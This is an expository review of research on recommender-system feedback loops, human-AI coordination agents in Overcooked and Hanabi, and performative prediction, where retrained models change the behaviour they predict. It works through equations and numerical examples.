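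Outside researchers can rarely run experiments on a platform's users, so they often use automated accounts that follow a script. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) reports that when such accounts started on political topics, recommendations turned to unrelated entertainment almost immediately, however long the accounts watched. This suggests a weak feedback loop, since the feed did not follow the accounts' apparent interest. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) reports that watch times between 3 and 60 seconds produced large and lasting differences in later recommendations. The two results are partly compatible, because the second study also found a weaker response to interest in narrow or complex topics.

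TikTok may respond more strongly. *AutoLike* (2025) reports that an analysis of data from 347 TikTok users found that 30% to 50% of videos were personalized, and that likes and follows had the most effect. According to *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), such engagement quickly narrowed what people saw. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites evidence that YouTube's recommender may forget earlier preferences after enough new activity, which would let people out of a narrow feed. Any of these findings may be out of date, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of TikTok were hard to reproduce and their results valid only for a short time.

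### Separating taste, strategy and exposure

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* also mentions a study of real watch histories in which people liked more of their recommended videos as time went on. Perhaps their tastes had changed, or the system had learned to pick better videos, or they had learned to use the like button to steer it. A simple equation shows why a platform's logs cannot settle this:

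$$\text{likes} = n\,(g + s)$$

Here $n$ is the number of videos of some kind that a person sees, $g$ is the share they like because they enjoy them, and $s$ is the extra share they like in order to steer the system. (If they hold back likes, $s$ is negative.) Suppose the system shows someone 100 cooking videos in March and they like 10, all because they enjoy them, so $g$ is 10% and $s$ is zero. In June they like 30. The system may have shown them 300 videos, $g$ may have risen to 30%, or $s$ may have risen to 20%, with the other two quantities unchanged in each case.

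Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to record what they recommended along with what people did, which would reveal $n$, though imperfectly. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommendations, notes that an article can appear on a recommended list without anyone looking at it. The system may also have found better cooking videos, which raises $g$ without any change in taste. The log contains only the sum of $g$ and $s$, so more data of the same kind would not separate them.

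An experiment could do so by varying each part independently. Automated accounts can isolate the system's response, because their behavior changes only when researchers change it. The audit *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) also copies TikTok accounts along with their history, so researchers can vary one setting and compare the feeds. To isolate exposure, a platform can randomly change what real people see. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports a five-week experiment that did this on Netflix, with eight groups of about a million users. Each group saw more of one kind of title, such as unscripted shows, in place of randomly chosen others.

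Measuring strategization requires comparing people who see the same items but have different beliefs about what their actions will do. Cen and colleagues made this comparison over ten minutes of listening. A fuller experiment would combine their method with the one used at Netflix. For several weeks, a platform would show randomly chosen users more cooking videos. Before and after this period, everyone would rate the same random set of videos in a private session that the platform promised not to learn from. People should follow the naive policy there because their ratings would not affect future recommendations, so a larger change in ratings among those shown more cooking videos would indicate a change in taste. The platform could then show everyone another fixed set and tell only half of them that their reactions would shape their feeds. The difference between the two halves' reactions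 would measure strategization.

This works only if people believe the promise and can drop their habits for the private session, and both are doubtful. Some of Cen and colleagues' participants browse in private mode because they don't want platforms to learn from what they do. People who had trained an AI in the ultimatum game kept rejecting unfair offers after they knew the training was over.

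## Cooperative agents paired with people who learn

In a cooperative task, the person and the agent share one reward, so neither gains by exploiting or misleading the other. By contrast, a listener who skips a song she likes to get a better feed is dealing with a platform whose interests may differ from hers. Even with a shared reward, the person and the agent can get in each other's way if each wrongly predicts what the other will do. Researchers mostly study this with simple games, where they can pair the same agent with a copy of itself, another program or a person, and compare the scores.

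### Why a wrong prediction costs more in cooperation

Programs that train only against themselves can beat human experts at games such as Go, even though people don't play the way the program does. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to explain why the same approach can fail in cooperation. In each tree, the agent chooses left or right, and then the person does.

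In the competitive game, the person tries to make the agent's reward as low as possible. The agent goes right, expecting the person to go left and give it a reward of 3. If the person goes right by mistake, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both try to get a high reward. The agent goes left because the reward is 8 if the person then goes right. If the person goes left by mistake, the reward is 1, the worst possible outcome.

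The same thing happens in any game of these two kinds. Let $R(a,h)$ be the agent's reward when it plays $a$ and the person plays $h$. A competitive agent that prepares for a perfect opponent expects the lowest reward that $a$ can lead to, and a cooperative agent that counts on a perfect partner expects the highest. Whatever the person actually does,

$$\text{competition: } R(a,h) \ge \min_{h'} R(a,h') \qquad \text{cooperation: } R(a,h) \le \max_{h'} R(a,h')$$

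When people make mistakes, the competitive agent therefore does at least as well as it expected, while the cooperative agent does no better. The competitive agent would win by more with a better model of the human, but it doesn't need one. Most encounters on the road are closer to the cooperative game, because a crash is bad for both sides.

### The 2019 Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested this idea in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players run a kitchen together. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. The five kitchens, or layouts, each make coordination difficult in a different way:

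- In Cramped Room, the cooks easily bump into each other.
- In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed for a different part of the job.
- In Coordination Ring, they block each other unless they circle in the same direction.
- In Forced Coordination, neither can make and serve a soup alone, so one has to hand ingredients and dishes to the other.
- In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it.

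The researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people for each layout and split them into two sets. They trained a model on each set using behavior cloning, which teaches a model to copy the actions people took in each state. They used the first model to train agents and the second, called a human proxy, to stand in for a person when testing them. The cloned models sometimes got stuck repeating an action, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

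The researchers then trained agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. One agent learned by self-play, with copies of itself as partners. Another learned by population-based training, in which three agents played with each other. A "human-aware" agent practiced with the cloned human. With the proxy as a partner, the self-play and population agents did far worse than they had with themselves, and often no better than a cloned human would have done. The human-aware agent did much better.

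Self-play agents from separate training runs also fail with each other. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, trained ten for each layout and measured the difference:

| Layout | Score with a copy of itself | Score with an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 |
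| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 |

At the original game's 20 points per soup, a pair in Coordination Ring drops from about 14 soups to two. Both agents are skilled, so the loss comes from incompatible habits. Kang and colleagues left out Asymmetric Advantages here because agents from separate runs generally did well together on it.

Carroll and colleagues also recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five layouts, for about a minute per layout. The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than when the agents were paired with the proxy. The reported statistics imply that the type of agent explained about 5% of the variation in scores remaining after accounting for the layout and which cook the person played. The test appears to treat each person's five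 games as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

Some participants did not try to cook and instead watched the agent or stood in its way. The researchers suspected that these participants were testing the agent's limits because they knew it was an AI. People did the same with the driverless shuttles and the one-passenger vehicle. Carroll and colleagues left the non-cooking participants' games out of the main analysis. With those games included, the human-aware agent's advantage over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

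A slightly wrong human model can also be worse than a crude assumption. The researchers built a planner that computed near-optimal moves for a given model of its partner. It worked well with the proxy when it had the proxy's exact rules. When it planned for the other cloned human but played with the proxy, the two got stuck in loops that could last for the rest of the game, and the planner scored lower than one that assumed a perfect partner. The setup contributed to this failure because neither side ever varied its choices, so neither could break the loop.

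### People learned the agent's routines

Real people could learn an agent's habits during the game and adjust to them, which the proxy could not do. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population agents always carried a finished soup to the counter by the same route, even when the other cook was in the way. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people worked this out as they played and stood elsewhere. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would circle in one direction for a given part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

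People can learn to work around a self-play agent's strange habits, which raises its score. The human-aware agent has fewer strange habits, so people gain less by learning them. This may be why the human-aware agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues offer this explanation as a guess. They watched games to see what people learned but did not measure it.

The human-aware agent could not take advantage of people's ability to learn, because the cloned human it practiced with never learned. The clone chose each action from the current state of the kitchen, so it behaved the same after ten collisions as before the first. Suppose a direct route saves two seconds per soup if the partner keeps clear, and each collision wastes five seconds. With a person who learns to keep clear after three collisions, the team loses 15 seconds over the first three soups and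 saves 24 over the next twelve. With a partner that never learns, the team loses 75 seconds over the same 15 soups. An agent that practices with this partner will learn to avoid the direct route, even though that route would save time overall with a person who learns.

The human-aware agent therefore learns a best response to how people played with each other. Its model of them can be accurate at the start of a game and out of date by the end. Carroll and colleagues suggested modeling how people learn, or periodically retraining the human model on games between people and the current agent.

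### Other-play

Collecting human games is slow, so several later methods train the agent without human data by preparing it for many possible partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies two strangers who have one chance to coordinate and no time to learn about each other.

A game with ten levers illustrates the problem. Two players each choose a lever without communicating and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 point and one pays 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and earn the full point with their own copies, but fail with a stranger who has settled on another. Nothing distinguishes the nine levers from each other, so two strangers who choose among them match only one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The lever that pays 0.9 is the only one both can identify, and they earn 0.9 every time if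 both choose it.

Other-play finds such choices by training an agent with a copy of itself that sees the game with its interchangeable parts relabeled. If $J$ is the expected score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' strategies, and $\phi$ is a relabeling drawn at random from the set $\Phi$ of those that leave the game unchanged, the method looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

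An agent that always pulls the third lever now has a partner that pulls a different one most of the time, so the habit no longer works.

Hu and colleagues applied other-play to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about color or number. The colors are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them. One self-play agent used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run read the same hint as "play your second card". Self-play agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with agents from other runs. Other-play raised the average across runs to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also practiced predicting which of their cards were playable.

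Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. With the other-play bot, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. Pairs of people average 17 points on *Hanab.live*, an online Hanabi site, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). Hu and colleagues varied which bot came first so that practice would not favor either one, but one game with each gave people little chance to learn a bot's habits.

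Other-play assumes that the partner shares no conventions with the agent and has reasoned about the game in the same way. Experienced human players do share conventions, and they may find an agent that ignores those conventions hard to read. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) found that people scored no better with a learned agent than with one that followed hand-written rules, and generally viewed the learned agent negatively. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that developers had trained the learned agent to play with unfamiliar teammates, but participants found it unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

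Human data seems to help agents cooperate with people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that two agents that used human data outscored human experts when each played with unfamiliar human partners. The experts still scored clearly higher when paired with other experts, with whom they probably shared the most conventions.

### Fictitious co-play

People also differ in skill. Other-play prepares an agent for a partner with different arbitrary habits, but that partner is always as good as the agent. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) addressed differences in both habits and skill with fictitious co-play. They trained 32 self-play agents for Overcooked from different random starting points so that they would develop different habits. They kept three versions of each agent: one from the start of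 training, one from the point where it earned half its final reward, and one from the end. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96.

The new agent needed the unfinished versions in its training to play well. With a human proxy, the agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when training included only the finished versions. With partners that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. An agent that trains only with experts apparently does not learn how to play when its partner is not helping.

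In a test with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that trained together, or an agent trained with a cloned human. Participants also preferred it to each of the others, though the preference over the agent trained with a cloned human was barely significant (p = 0.047). Where there were two pots, people and this agent used both about equally, while the other agents strongly favored one.

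Carroll and colleagues had considered whether the cloned human helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations, and thought this unlikely. But fictitious co-play did better with no human data, so variety must account for at least some of the benefit. Strouse and colleagues trained their cloned players on a third less human data than Carroll and colleagues had, and the clones played worse in two of the five layouts, so the comparison doesn't show that human data is useless.

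Strouse and colleagues stopped the 96 partners from learning while the new agent trained, so the agent had to adapt to them rather than the reverse. The agent has a memory, so it can adjust to a partner during a game. But no partner in the pool ever learns the agent's habits, the same limitation the cloned human had.

The human participants tried to adapt to their partners. One described some partners as chaotic and wrote, "I could not find a way to adapt to them". Another said that working out a strategy took quite some time with some partners but was almost instant with others. Participants had little time to adapt, because each game lasted a minute and each of the four games in a layout had a different partner.

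### New partners in new kitchens

Strouse and colleagues found little improvement from adding partners beyond 32, and partners that all train in the same kitchen can end up with similar habits. Kang and colleagues got more variety by penalizing partners for entering particular states, such as standing in a certain spot, which forced them to find other ways to do the job. Agents from separate runs of their method scored 316 when paired in Coordination Ring, compared with 166 for fictitious co-play. When 40 people played one-minute games with the agents, Kang and colleagues' agent also scored highest in all five layouts and collided least with its human partner.

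A household robot would have to work in unfamiliar kitchens as well as with unfamiliar people. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count more than 700 papers on coordination with new partners in Overcooked, and say almost all of them neglect new environments. Their method trains partners through self-play in many randomly generated kitchens, saves early, middle and late versions of them, and then trains a new agent with these partners in similar kitchens. The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do.

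Each of 73 participants was assigned to one layout, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, and played one game with each of six agents. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never trained in either layout and four of the others had trained specifically for them. Participants rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

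It is unclear how much of this success came from the variety of partners. By the researchers' own measure, their partners were no more varied in behavior than those in fictitious co-play. Without the prediction task, agents from separate runs coordinated clearly worse. The method that trained in many kitchens but only by self-play had neither the varied partners nor the prediction task, so its lower score with people could be due to the lack of either or both.

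The agent does adjust to its partner's skill. When two pots each need more onions and the partner is skilled, the agent puts its onion in the nearer pot because it can count on the partner to fill the other. With a beginner, it completes the fuller pot so that at least one soup starts cooking. Its estimate of people's skill loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported. But skill is stable over one short game, and an agent can estimate it without recognizing that a person has begun to anticipate the agent's moves. As in fictitious co-play, the agent trained with partners that had stopped learning.

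### A flat score that hid a change

Longer contact with one partner is less common in these studies. *CooT* (2025) paired people with the same agent for eight rounds in a row, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) used four-minute games. Both tested agents that infer how their partner plays. It is easier to see what people learn when the agent stays the same. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), McDonald and Gonzalez had 23 people play 20 games each with a fixed self-play agent in Cramped Room. Another 36 people played 20 games in pairs.

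The human pairs improved steadily. The teams of a person and an agent showed no significant change in score from the first game to the last, and delivered far fewer dishes than the 7.5 per game that the agent averaged with a copy of itself. But the people in these teams delivered a growing share of the dishes while the agent delivered fewer, which suggests that the people were learning even though the scores didn't show it.

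If $h$ is the number of dishes the person delivers and $a$ the number the agent delivers, then

$$\text{team score} = h + a$$

A team gets the same score whether the person delivers one dish and the agent four, or the person delivers three and the agent two. The agent's strategy was fixed throughout, so the change must have started with the people.

McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people did keep learning, but that their improvement didn't show in the score because the agent could do most of the work alone. They also think that people preferred delivering dishes to loading onions. Pay may have contributed, since participants earned three cents per dish and some may have believed that only their own deliveries counted. It is also unclear whether the new division of labor was a best response to the agent, since it didn't raise the score. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept,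 and 20 short games in one session cannot show whether the change would last.

Other work supports the idea that a team's score is a poor measure of how its members work together. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measured how often one player's actions in Overcooked relied on the other's when agents played with both cloned and real human partners. It found that leading agents could earn high scores while barely cooperating.

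A change in who does what can make an agent's model of the person inaccurate even if the team's score stays flat. A model trained on the first few games would predict that the person will leave most finished soups to the agent. In later games, an agent using that model would go to collect soups that the person was already reaching for. The team might still deliver as many dishes as before, so an engineer who monitored only the score would see no reason to update the model.

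## What happens when a model is retrained on the behavior it caused

When engineers find that a model of human behavior is out of date, they usually retrain it on recent data, and people then start responding to the new model. Researchers study whether this process settles down, and whether the result is useful, in a field called performative prediction. A prediction is performative when deploying the model changes the behavior it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the framework that most later work builds on.

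In a hypothetical example, an automated car approaches a crossing and its model predicts the chance that a person waiting at the curb will step out. The higher the prediction, the earlier the car slows. People who cross there every day learn this and step out more often. Before the cars arrived, 10% of people stepped out, so the first model predicts 10%. After a month of use, 17% step out. The engineers retrain the model to predict 17%, the cars slow even earlier, and a month later 21.9% of people step out.

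### Stable and optimal models

Let $\theta$ be the numbers that define a model, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be its loss, or error, on an observation $z$. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}$ is the function that gives, for each deployed model, the data that people produce once it is in use. At the crossing, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ describes how often people step out in front of a car that runs model $\theta$. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it causes:

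$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Retraining does not search for that model. It takes the data that the current model $\theta_{\text{old}}$ has caused and picks, from all candidate models $\varphi$, the one that fits them best, as if they would stay the same:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})}\big[\ell(z;\varphi)\big]$$

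A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the behavior it caused would leave it unchanged. Engineers can confirm this by retraining the model once. They would have to know how people respond to every other possible model to confirm that it is optimal, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time when nobody makes a forecast, and each point by which a forecast exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the real chance. A forecast of 62.5% is stable because it matches the chance it produces. But a forecast of 66.7% has the lowest average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

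The difference is small for this coin. Perdomo and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the distance between stable and optimal models, and this limit shrinks as people respond less to the model. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) notes that the limit is often too loose to be useful, and that the stable model sometimes has the highest performative risk of any model.

### When retraining settles down

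Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. People must respond weakly enough, which the theorem measures with a sensitivity $\varepsilon$. If two models differ by one unit, the data they cause may differ by at most $\varepsilon$ units. (The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.)

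The other two conditions concern the loss. It must be smooth, so that a small change in the data changes the slope of the loss by at most $L$ times as much. It must also curve upward everywhere with a curvature of at least $\gamma$. The lowest point of a steep bowl hardly moves when the data shift a little, but the lowest point of a shallow dish can slide a long way. Together, the conditions ensure that each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon L/\gamma$. Retraining therefore converges if

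$$\varepsilon\,\frac{L}{\gamma} < 1$$

For a model that predicts a single number and minimizes squared error, $L$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so $\varepsilon$ only has to be below 1. At the crossing, this means a one-point rise in the prediction must change behavior by less than one point.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples could describe a traffic app. If the app puts the chance of a jam at one half or more, every driver avoids the road and there is no jam. If the prediction is any lower, they all take the road and it jams. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable prediction exists.

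Abrupt responses like this occur wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. For instance, schools may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin that the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists doubt that any fast algorithm exists for that problem. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and people's behavior changes linearly with the model.

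Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. Engineers retrain many times, each time on all the data so far, keep every model, and pick one at random for each prediction. For suitable losses, no single model would do much better than this mixture on the data that the mixture causes. This guarantee requires no assumption about how people respond, and their response may even depend on every model deployed before. In the traffic example, the models in the mixture are clustered just below one half, close to the optimum. But the guarantee only compares models on the same data, so if the mixture has made people erratic, it can be stable and still predict them badly.

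### The crossing, month by month

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a form of response simple enough to work out by hand. Let $f_t(x)$ be the prediction that the deployed model makes in situation $x$. The expected outcome is a stable part $s(x)$, which does not depend on the model, plus $\beta$ times the prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = s(x) + \beta f_t(x)$$

The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average outcome, so retraining gives

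$$f_{t+1} = s + \beta f_t$$

A stable prediction $f^*$ has to satisfy $f^* = s + \beta f^*$, which means that $f^* = s/(1-\beta)$. Subtracting this equation from the previous one shows how the distance to the stable prediction changes:

$$f_{t+1} - f^* = \beta\,(f_t - f^*)$$

At the crossing, $s$ is 0.10 and $\beta$ is 0.7.

| Model in use | Its prediction | People who step out |
|---|---|---|
| Trained before deployment | 10% | 17% |
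| Retrained once | 17% | 21.9% |
| Retrained twice | 21.9% | 25.3% |
| Retrained three times | 25.3% | 27.7% |
| Stable model | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The gap between the model's prediction and the stable prediction shrinks by 30% each month, and after nine retrainings it is within one percentage point. The model then looks excellent, since it predicts that a third of people will step out and a third do. But 23 of those 33 percentage points are a response to the car, which an engineer might mistake for boldness in the people at this crossing.

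The stable model is also far from optimal, with an average squared error of 0.22. A model that always predicts 0% has an error of only 0.10, because the car then never slows in advance and 90% of people wait. This model is performatively optimal, but no engineer should want it, because performative risk measures prediction error, not what happens to the pedestrians. A recommender can similarly improve its score by making its audience easier to predict.

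Two rounds of retraining are enough to measure how strongly people respond, because each new model is in effect an experiment on the people who meet it. Hardt shows that the ratio of two successive changes in the prediction gives $\beta$:

$$\beta = \frac{f_{t+2} - f_{t+1}}{f_{t+1} - f_t} = \frac{0.219 - 0.17}{0.17 - 0.10} = \frac{0.049}{0.07} = 0.7$$

The stable part is then $0.17 - 0.7 \times 0.10 = 0.10$, and the stable prediction is $0.10/0.3$, or 33.3%. The engineers could adopt that prediction after two months instead of retraining for nine.

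They would need a lot of data, though. With 1,000 recorded crossings a month, the margin of error on $\beta$ is about ±0.5. The true value could then be 0.2, in which case predictions settle almost at once, or 1.2, in which case they never settle. With 100,000 crossings a month, the margin falls to about ±0.05.

### Negative and very strong feedback

If $\beta$ is negative, predicting an outcome makes it less likely. Suppose a road jams on 60% of evenings when there is no forecast, and $\beta$ is −0.5 because drivers avoid a road when an app warns them about it. A first forecast of 60% reduces the actual chance of a jam to 30%. The retrained model predicts 30%, more drivers return, and the chance rises to 45%. The next forecasts are 45%, 37.5% and 41.3%, alternating above and below 40% as they approach it. If drivers responded more strongly, with $\beta$ at −1.2, the first forecast would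 reduce the chance of a jam to zero. The retrained model would then predict no jams, drivers would return, and the chance would rise back to 60%, so the forecasts would keep alternating between 60% and 0%.

Positive feedback can also be too strong for the predictions to settle. In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. If $s$ is 10 seconds and $\beta$ is 1.2, retraining from a prediction of 10 seconds gives 22, 36.4 and 53.7 seconds, and the predictions keep growing. The formula for the stable prediction gives −50 seconds, which is meaningless as a watch time, and each retraining moves the prediction further from it.

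Hardt's remedy is regularization, a penalty on large predictions that engineers normally use to keep a model from fitting noise. If training minimizes $(f-y)^2 + \delta f^2$, where $\delta$ sets the size of the penalty, the update becomes

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

Each round now multiplies the distance to the resting point by $\beta/(1+\delta)$. With $\delta$ at 0.5, this factor is $1.2/1.5 = 0.8$, so each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance. The predictions rise from 10 seconds to 14.7, 18.4 and 21.4, and approach 33.3.

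People would then watch for 50 seconds on average, so the model's predictions stay a third too low however often the platform retrains it. Hardt claims that the ranking survives. A video with a stable part of 20 seconds would get a prediction of 66.7 seconds, still twice the other video's. In his illustration, retraining eventually ranks by quality even if clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality. This could be slow, since removing nine tenths of the initial error takes 22 rounds of retraining when $\beta$ is 0.9 and there is no penalty.

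The ranking stays the same only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Hardt's equations allow $\beta$ to vary between videos, so a worse video can rank above a better one. A video with a stable part of 15 seconds and a $\beta$ of 0.9 would settle at 25 seconds, below the video with a stable part of only 10 seconds, which settles at 33.3. This could happen if some videos benefit more than others from a prominent position.

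Predictions that are too low can be acceptable on a platform that only needs a ranking, but not in a car. With the same penalty, the model at the crossing would predict that 12.5% of people step out when almost 19% do. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that adding regularization until retraining converges can remove the meaningful stable models, leaving engineers with a stable model of little use.

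### What breaks the guarantees

Hardt's result holds only if the stable part exists. If $s$ were zero for every video, penalized retraining would shrink all the predictions toward zero but keep them in the first model's order. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, users' interest in an item changed each time they saw it, so there was no stable part for retraining to recover.

The data must also keep including every kind of situation, though some may become rarer. This often fails in practice. For example, a bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a case in which every applicant would repay, but the bank's simple model can raise its rating of one group only by lowering its rating of a much larger one. With complete data, the model would rate both groups equally.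 If the model starts out favoring the smaller group even slightly, the bank lends only to that group and sees only that group repay, so retraining pushes the model to its most extreme setting. This happens even if nobody responds to the model.

One proposed remedy is to keep rejected applicants in the training data and assume the worst about them, within a plausible range of repayment rates. The resulting model stays within a known distance of the stable one, and the distance shrinks as the range narrows. A car that stops whenever its model predicts that someone will step out has a similar gap in its data, because it can't record who would have waited if it had kept going.

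People may also respond slowly. In Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, behavior depends on the previous behavior as well as on the current model. In one example, the outcome is

$$y_t = 1 + \varepsilon y_{t-1} + \varepsilon f_t$$

Retraining sets the prediction $f_t$ equal to the previous outcome $y_{t-1}$, so the two effects add up to a feedback of $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.6, the feedback is 1.2 and predictions grow without limit, whereas they would settle if only the current model mattered. Brown and colleagues also study leaving each model in place until behavior settles, which can reduce the number of retrainings. Waiting would not help in this example, because the feedback would then be $0.6/(1-0.6)$, or 1.5.

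Slow responses also distort the estimate of $\beta$. Suppose that each month, behavior at the crossing moves only halfway toward its full response. The predictions would go from 10% to 13.5% and 16.5%, and the ratio would give an estimate of 0.85 instead of 0.7. The engineers would still correctly calculate that predictions will level off at 33.3%, but they would think only 5% of people step out for reasons of their own.

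The estimate is even less reliable if people keep learning. If $\beta$ is 0.5 in the first month and 0.7 in the second, the predictions go from 10% to 15% and then 20.5%. The ratio of the second increase to the first is 1.1, which wrongly suggests that the predictions will grow forever. Hardt shows that the influence of the starting point still fades when retraining without a penalty, as long as the size of $\beta$ stays below some limit under 1. But if people's response never settles, there may be no single stable model for retraining to reach.

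The stable model can also move for outside reasons, such as a new school near the crossing. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, proved that under conditions like those of Perdomo and colleagues, retraining follows a moving stable model, and that its total excess error grows with the total distance the stable model moves. Feedback increases the lag. If the stable prediction rises by one percentage point a month, a model without feedback stays one point behind, while the model at the crossing falls 3.3 points behind. People who do not respond to the model weaken the feedback. If a quarter of the pedestrians are visitors who know nothing about the cars, it falls from 0.7 to 0.525.

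All of this assumes that engineers can measure behavior almost exactly. In Perdomo and colleagues' result for limited data, the number of observations needed each round grows exponentially with the number of recorded features. With ten features and one outcome, halving the acceptable error would require about two thousand times as much data. Farina and Perdomo's mixture needs far less data.

A sample can also mislead if the people in it have already responded to the model. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routing app that a company tests in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the testers behave as the app predicts and everyone else does the opposite, so the app fails on release despite doing well in the test. The more the app changes its testers' behavior, the less the company can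 safely conclude about other drivers.

One example uses records of 60,147 people in Germany who had lost their jobs. Within two weeks, 1,816 of them changed in at least one recorded feature. If those changes were responses to predictions, the model's loss on the wider population could exceed its loss on the sample by up to 0.3, on a scale where guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of this limit, and the responses of those 1,816 people, 3% of the total, account for the rest. The limit is a worst case, so the actual gap may be much smaller.

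### An experiment with people and models

*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) tested part of this loop with real people. Its motivating example is a company whose model suggests diagnoses to doctors and then learns from their final decisions. Each new model is better than the last if the doctors improve on the suggestions, and worse if the suggestions mislead them. In both cases, the process stops when the doctors' decisions are exactly as good as the model's suggestions. Without an independent check on the diagnoses, the company cannot tell whether their accuracy at that point is high or low.

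The participants solved knapsack problems, which have a known best answer. Each problem showed 18 items with weights and values, and the participant had three minutes to choose the most valuable set that stayed under a weight limit. The analysis includes 1,289 of the 1,408 participants, and each of the 1,289 solved ten problems. Some saw suggestions from one of six models, whose average quality ranged from 72% to 92% of the best possible value.

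| Quality of the suggestions | Quality of people's answers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 90.9% |
| 72% (worst model) | 89.4% |
| 92% (best model) | 92.6% |

People's answers were much better than the worst model's suggestions but barely better than the best model's, and that small difference could be due to chance. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a company starting with any of these models would end up at about 92%. The feedback was weak, because suggestions that were 20 points better improved people's answers by only about three points, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of roughly 0.16. A company starting from the worst model would therefore be close to the stable point after two or three retrainings.

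The stable point is less than two points above what people achieved alone. It could have been higher, because people sometimes submitted the worse of their own answer and the suggestion, even though the screen showed the value of both. Raising the bonus, to as much as 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%, made no significant difference, but the researchers tested this only on people who had no suggestions.

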